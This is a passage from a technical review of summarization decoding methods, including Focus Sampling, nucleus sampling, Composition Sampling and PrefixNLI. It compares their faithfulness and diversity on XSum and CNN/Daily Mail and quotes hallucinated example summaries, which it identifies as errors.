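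When the distribution t_X is peaked, nearly every draw contains the same leading words, so beam search keeps writing the same sentence. A smoother distribution makes the sets differ more, but they also miss needed words more often. That would explain why PegFAME produced more distinct summaries than RobFAME and why its entailment fell more. The researchers suggest controlling how peaked t_X is to choose between variety and faithfulness.

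Focus Sampling introduced errors into the summaries of the passport article. With its full vocabulary, PegFAME correctly wrote of "forged Australian passports" and a killing in Dubai. With Focus Sampling it produced five different summaries, which all have "Australian visas" instead of passports and never mention Dubai. Two put the killing "in a car bombing", which is not in the article, and one puts it "in the Arab city of Emirates". With fixed lists, PegFAME wrote "visas" from its top 1,000 tokens and "passports" from its top 10,000. The article's central word apparently ranks below the first thousand, which may explain why the sampled summaries have "visas" instead.

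RobFAME's three summaries are no better. In one, Australia asks Israel to end an investigation into "an alleged plot to murder an Australian terror suspect".

Nucleus sampling made wilder mistakes. One PEGASUS summary names two invented agents who killed "an Soros geneticist in Dubai in 2015", and one from PegFAME mentions "the bombing of a kayaker". But drawing words at random also produced some of the better alternative summaries. With top-k sampling, PEGASUS wrote that Australia had asked Israel to withdraw a diplomat over forged passports used "to kill a Hamas operative in January". Everything in that summary except "Hamas" is in the article. A reader who could pick the best of ten summaries might prefer the randomly sampled set, although its average score is lower.

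### Later ways to get variety

Composition Sampling, by Narayan, Simões and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Focus Attention, also makes the random choice before writing begins. It first draws a list of names, dates and numbers, then uses beam search to write a sentence that mentions them. Different lists lead to summaries about different things, whereas different vocabularies in Focus Sampling may change only the wording. A stricter version of Composition Sampling removes any name that is not in the document.

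Aralikatte and colleagues compared the methods on five summaries for each of 50 XSum articles whose human-written summaries mention names or numbers that the articles lack. Self-BLEU measures how much the five overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

| | Different summaries out of 5 | Self-BLEU | Entailment | Entailment with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus Sampling (PegFAME) | 2.6 | 89.5 | 23 | 24 |
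| Nucleus sampling (PEGASUS) | 5.0 | 26.2 | 24 | 40 |
| Composition Sampling | 4.7 | 58.9 | 27 | 37 |
| Composition Sampling, strict | 3.5 | 76.9 | 43 | 44 |

Here Focus Sampling no longer had higher entailment than nucleus sampling. The base models differ, though, and this PEGASUS was larger and much better to begin with. Nucleus sampling lowered its entailment by 16 points, while Focus Sampling lowered PegFAME's by only one. The strict version of Composition Sampling also lowered entailment by only one point and produced more varied summaries. For the full XSum test set, Narayan and colleagues list the same ROUGE scores for Focus Sampling as the 2021 paper gives for the fixed list of 10,000 tokens, so those figures probably do not describe random draws.

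Research on decoding has since moved towards other goals. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), associates variety between tokens mainly with earlier methods. Newer methods steer whole outputs, for example with a classifier that favours safe or accurate text, or save time by producing several tokens at once. For variety, the survey still describes top-k and nucleus sampling, temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even, and Diverse Beam Search, which divides the partial outputs into groups and encourages the groups to differ. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) notes that methods like nucleus sampling mostly vary the wording, while structured searches can explore different content but need much more computation.

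The tradeoff remains. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 language models did not reliably rank acceptable next tokens above unacceptable ones. To test a token, they added it to an unfinished text, let the model complete the text, and had another model judge the result. A strict cutoff excluded many good tokens, and a loose one let in bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better. The losses also multiply, so if a cutoff removes a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% remain. The ranking problem affects every method that cuts off a ranked list of next tokens, including top-k and nucleus sampling. Focus Sampling uses a different list, but PegFAME made a similar ranking error when it put "visas" above "passports".

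Raising the temperature does not solve the problem, because much of the added probability goes to bad tokens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that training chatbots on human preferences narrows the range of their answers, and that changing the temperature afterwards can't restore that range.

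## What automatic scorers and human raters found about faithfulness

Focus Attention scores slightly higher for faithfulness on XSum than the base summarizers when it generates one summary per article with beam search and the full vocabulary. The table gives Aralikatte and colleagues' results, where BERTFaithful is the percentage of summaries that the classifier labels as faithful.

| | ROUGE-L | Entailment | FEQA | BERTFaithful |
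|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTaS2S | 33.90 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| RobFAME | 34.81 | 41.3 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| PEGASUS | 37.03 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| PegFAME | 37.46 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 27.3 |

RobFAME's gains in faithfulness over RoBERTaS2S were statistically significant, but PegFAME's gains over PEGASUS were not and could be due to chance. The choice of base summarizer mattered more than Focus Attention did. PEGASUS without Focus Attention scored higher than RobFAME in every column.

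Part of RobFAME's gain may come from better-formed sentences. RoBERTaS2S repeated a rare or content word in 24.2% of its summaries, and RobFAME in 20.7%. Some repetitions are also factual errors, such as the claim that "Australia has asked Australia" to withdraw a diplomat. PEGASUS repeated such a word in only 6.0% of its summaries, so Focus Attention had less repetition to correct.

### Lower scores on CNN and Daily Mail stories

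Summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset are several sentences long and reuse much of the story's wording. On this dataset, RobFAME scored lower than RoBERTaS2S on both entailment (87.3 against 88.8) and FEQA (35.2 against 37.3). PegFAME scored slightly higher than PEGASUS on entailment (91.0 against 90.9) and FEQA (41.1 against 40.3).

Aralikatte and colleagues suggest that RobFAME could not copy enough words from the story because its attention to the document starts from random values. But the same is true of RoBERTaS2S, so this doesn't explain why adding Focus Attention lowered the scores. Perhaps the focus bias also favours words related to those in the story, which would hurt when a good summary keeps the story's own words. The researchers had expected the bias to learn to favour source words on a dataset like this one.

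Aralikatte and colleagues also warn that the two FEQA scores are not fully comparable, because RobFAME's summaries were about three words longer and FEQA generated 1.2 more questions from each on average. The score for not contradicting the story hardly changed (96.4 and 96.3), so the fall in entailment probably reflects details that the story neither supports nor contradicts.

### How well the scorers match human judgment

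Nobody rated the summaries by hand for the 2021 study. Aralikatte and colleagues cite the expense of human evaluation and evidence that it is flawed, and they offer BERTFaithful as a substitute. To check the scorers, they set aside 50 of the 500 annotated XSum pairs. The correlation with the annotators' judgments was 0.44 for entailment and 0.39 for BERTFaithful, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 50 pairs, the true correlations could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.6. Journalists wrote all 50 summaries, so the check doesn't show how well BERTFaithful judges errors in machine-written summaries.

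The larger 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues also supports the entailment score, which had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-L. They also used entailment to choose among four systems' summaries of each article. Annotators had judged 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% of the best single system's summaries.

However, a system can get a high entailment score by copying, since a document always implies its own first sentence. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using the score together with ROUGE. Copying probably explains little of RobFAME's gain, because its ROUGE-L score also rose and the share of its words that occur in the article increased only slightly, from 71.1% to 72.5%.

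FEQA is the weakest of the three on XSum. Durmus and colleagues found in their own tests that it matched human judgments better than other measures did, but every measure did much worse on XSum than on CNN and Daily Mail stories. *GO FIGURE* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, between FEQA and the errors that annotators marked in 250 machine-written XSum summaries. Maynez and colleagues got the same figure for a similar question-answering score. One reason is that the questions come from the summary, so an invented detail can lead to a question about something that never happened.

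### Human ratings in 2022

The first human ratings of Focus Attention came a year later, in the study by Narayan and colleagues that introduced Composition Sampling. Raters graded summaries of 50 XSum articles against the articles themselves, from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 4 (entirely faithful). They also graded pairs of summaries of the same article, without seeing the article, from 1 (identical) to 4 (diverse). Each score is the average of three people's grades.

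| | Faithfulness with beam search | Faithfulness when sampled | Diversity when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus Sampling (PegFAME) | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| Nucleus sampling (PEGASUS) | 2.52 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| Composition Sampling | 2.63 | 2.37 | 2.73 |
| Composition Sampling, strict | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues conclude that Focus Sampling produces diverse and faithful summaries more effectively than nucleus sampling. However, human raters scored Focus Sampling slightly lower for faithfulness, though the difference was not significant, and much lower for diversity. On average, the raters placed its pairs of summaries between "identical" and "somewhat identical".

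A likely reason for the different result is that nucleus sampling now had the advantage of the larger PEGASUS, which has 568 million parameters, compared with about 463 million for PegFAME. In 2021, the researchers had run it on PegFAME itself and on a PEGASUS of the same size. The switch from a program to human raters does not explain the change, because the two methods' entailment scores were also nearly equal on these 50 articles.

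For the same reason, the scores of 2.19 and 2.52 don't show that Focus Attention makes summaries less faithful. Showing that would require ratings of the smaller PEGASUS, which the study did not include. Focus Sampling lowered PegFAME's score by 0.31 points, while sampling from PEGASUS lowered its score by 0.52, and Focus Sampling also changed the summaries much less.

The articles were also difficult, since their human-written summaries mention details that the articles lack. In an earlier study, raters gave PEGASUS 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5 for such articles and 4.20 for the rest. Still, about 7,800 of the 11,300 XSum test articles are like this, so the selection is harder than average but not unusual.

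The study's ROUGE scores for Focus Sampling match those of the fixed 10,000-token list, but the human ratings seem to be based on random draws, because a fixed list would have produced the same summary five times.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found that human ratings have a weakness too: people often call a summary faithful when only most of it is. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four collections and compared the results with the human verdict on the whole summary. In two collections, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence judgments than to the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

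Zhang and colleagues left out single-sentence summaries like those in XSum, but they found the same pattern when they split sentences into separate claims. The 2022 raters' scale also had two middle grades for partial credit, so an average of 2.00 doesn't show how many summaries were free of errors.

Wan and colleagues collected ratings of 200 XSum summaries that BART generated with each decoding method. The share with no factual error was 32.0% for nucleus sampling and 43.5% for beam search.

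### Choosing the names first

Composition Sampling was the most faithful of the sampling methods. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, introduced the summarizer that it uses, FROST. For each training article, they extracted the names, dates and numbers from the human summary and placed this list, the entity chain, in front of it. The network learns to write the chain first and then the summary. If d is the document, c the chain and s the summary, the probability of the whole output is

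p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) × p(s | c, d)

Composition Sampling draws the entity chain with nucleus sampling, and its strict version deletes names that are absent from the source document before generating the summary. The decoder is not constrained to use exactly the names in the chain, but in the training data the names in the chain and the summary always match.

With the deletion step, sampling hardly reduced faithfulness, which was rated 2.75, compared with 2.78 for beam search alone. Diversity fell from 2.73 to 2.25 because fewer names are left to choose from, but it was still well above the 1.84 of Focus Sampling.

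The 2021 tests of FROST show how much faithfulness depends on the training summaries. On 50 difficult articles, deleting names absent from the article raised the human rating for faithfulness from 3.31 to 3.53 out of 5. Keeping those names but training only on the roughly 63,000 of 204,000 articles whose summaries mention nothing missing from them gave 3.55. Doing both gave 3.85. Focus Attention's topic loss uses the unfiltered summaries, so similar filtering might help it too, though neither study tried this.

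On 50 easier articles in these tests, the two changes together raised FROST's human rating from 4.13 to 4.41, but its entailment score fell from 0.589 to 0.533. Narayan and colleagues conclude that entailment does not reliably indicate faithfulness for such articles. A rise of one or two points in the entailment score, like those in the 2021 results for Focus Attention, is therefore weak evidence that readers would notice a difference.

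### A single score for faithfulness and variety

A system can be perfectly faithful by repeating one good sentence, or very diverse by writing nonsense. To penalize both, Narayan and colleagues proposed EDNA, the harmonic mean of two quantities:

EDNA = 2E(1 − S) / (E + 1 − S)

E is the entailment score, and S is the average probability that one summary in the set implies another. EDNA is the harmonic mean of E and 1 − S. If E is 0.8 and S is 0.9, the summaries are faithful but nearly interchangeable, and EDNA is only 0.18. An ordinary average of 0.8 and 0.1 would be 0.45.

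Focus Sampling had an EDNA score of 0.09, compared with 0.30 for nucleus sampling on PEGASUS and 0.30 for Composition Sampling, or 0.35 in its strict version. Focus Sampling's summaries implied one another more often than those of any other method. Their average S was 0.62, compared with 0.10 for nucleus sampling on PEGASUS. Calculating EDNA from Focus Sampling's average E and S would give about 0.29 rather than 0.09, so the researchers probably calculated EDNA for each article and then averaged the results.

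EDNA's correlation with the raters' grades was 0.48 for faithfulness but only 0.17 for diversity. Self-BLEU, which just measures overlap in wording, had a correlation of 0.88 with the diversity grades, with its sign reversed. The two separate human ratings are therefore more informative about Focus Sampling than its low EDNA score.

### "Welsall" and "Falkock"

One XSum article reports that the English football club Walsall has signed a defender named Leahy from the Scottish club Falkirk. The article never mentions his first name, which is Luke. With beam search and the full vocabulary, PegFAME produces a made-up first name in "Alex Leahy" but spells both clubs' names correctly. With Focus Sampling, all five summaries begin with "Welsall", and Falkirk becomes "Falkiri" or "Falkock". The player is "Adebayu Leahys" in one summary, and his name is broken into fragments in the others.

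Missing subword tokens are a likely cause, although Narayan and colleagues do not discuss it. The vocabulary stores rare names in pieces, so if the random draw includes "Falk" but not the piece that completes "Falkirk", the decoder has to continue with another piece. The 500 frequent tokens that Focus Sampling always keeps would not help, because they are mostly function words. Drawing whole names avoids this problem, and so does drawing from the full vocabulary at each step, as long as the right piece is probable enough.

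The same article shows that some of the diversity in the other methods is worthless. Nucleus sampling on PEGASUS spelled both clubs' names correctly in all five summaries but called the player Adam, Matt, Tyrone, Jason and Chris. Ordinary Composition Sampling also gave him five different first names. The strict version called him "Leahy" every time, and its summaries differed only in which details from the article they included, such as the free transfer.

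### Checking the sentence as it grows

Later methods try to assess the meaning of an unfinished sentence before adding the next word. Wan and colleagues had the summarizer complete the sentence for each candidate word, scored the results for faithfulness, and favoured the words that led to higher scores. Human raters found no factual error in 56.5% of the resulting XSum summaries, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search. The summaries also ranked as the most informative of five methods in a separate set of judgments, although their ROUGE-L score was 1.8 points lower than beam search's.

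Completing a sentence for every candidate is slow, and an error in the completion can count against a word that was fine. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to judge the partial sentence directly. It estimates the probability p that the document supports the words so far, meaning that some sensible ending would make the whole sentence faithful. If p is below 0.5 for a candidate word, the method changes the word's logit z to

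z + λ log(p / (1 − p))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a word with p = 0.4 loses 0.4 and a word with p = 0.1 loses 2.2. Words with p above 0.5 keep their logits.

Like Focus Attention, this method changes the scores just before the softmax. But its penalty depends on the whole sentence so far, so it could lower the score of "admitted" after "Israel" without lowering it after another subject.

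Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 XSum articles with Llama models of three sizes. They used MiniCheck, another trained classifier, to measure the share of summary sentences that the article supports.

| | MiniCheck: ordinary decoding | With PrefixNLI | ROUGE-L: ordinary decoding | With PrefixNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
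| 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 14.9 | 14.5 |

On XSum, faithfulness rose for every model while ROUGE-L fell slightly. The researchers attribute the fall to XSum's reference summaries, which contain unsupported details that a more faithful summary leaves out. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, whose reference summaries are more faithful, ROUGE-L rose for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. Focus Attention's higher ROUGE scores on XSum are therefore hard to interpret, because a system can also increase its overlap with the references by learning to add the same kinds of unsupported details that journalists do.

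The evidence for PrefixNLI is again automatic. The classifier that steers the decoder and the one that scores the summaries both test for entailment, so they may miss the same errors. GPT-4.1, used as a second scorer, also gave higher faithfulness scores with the method for all three models. The steering classifier is much less reliable near the start of a sentence. In the first third, it had an F1 score of only 27 out of 100 for detecting unsupported text, a measure that combines how many errors it catches with how often its warnings are right. The method also slows generation, from 1.7 to 4.8 seconds per summary for the smallest model and from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds for the largest.
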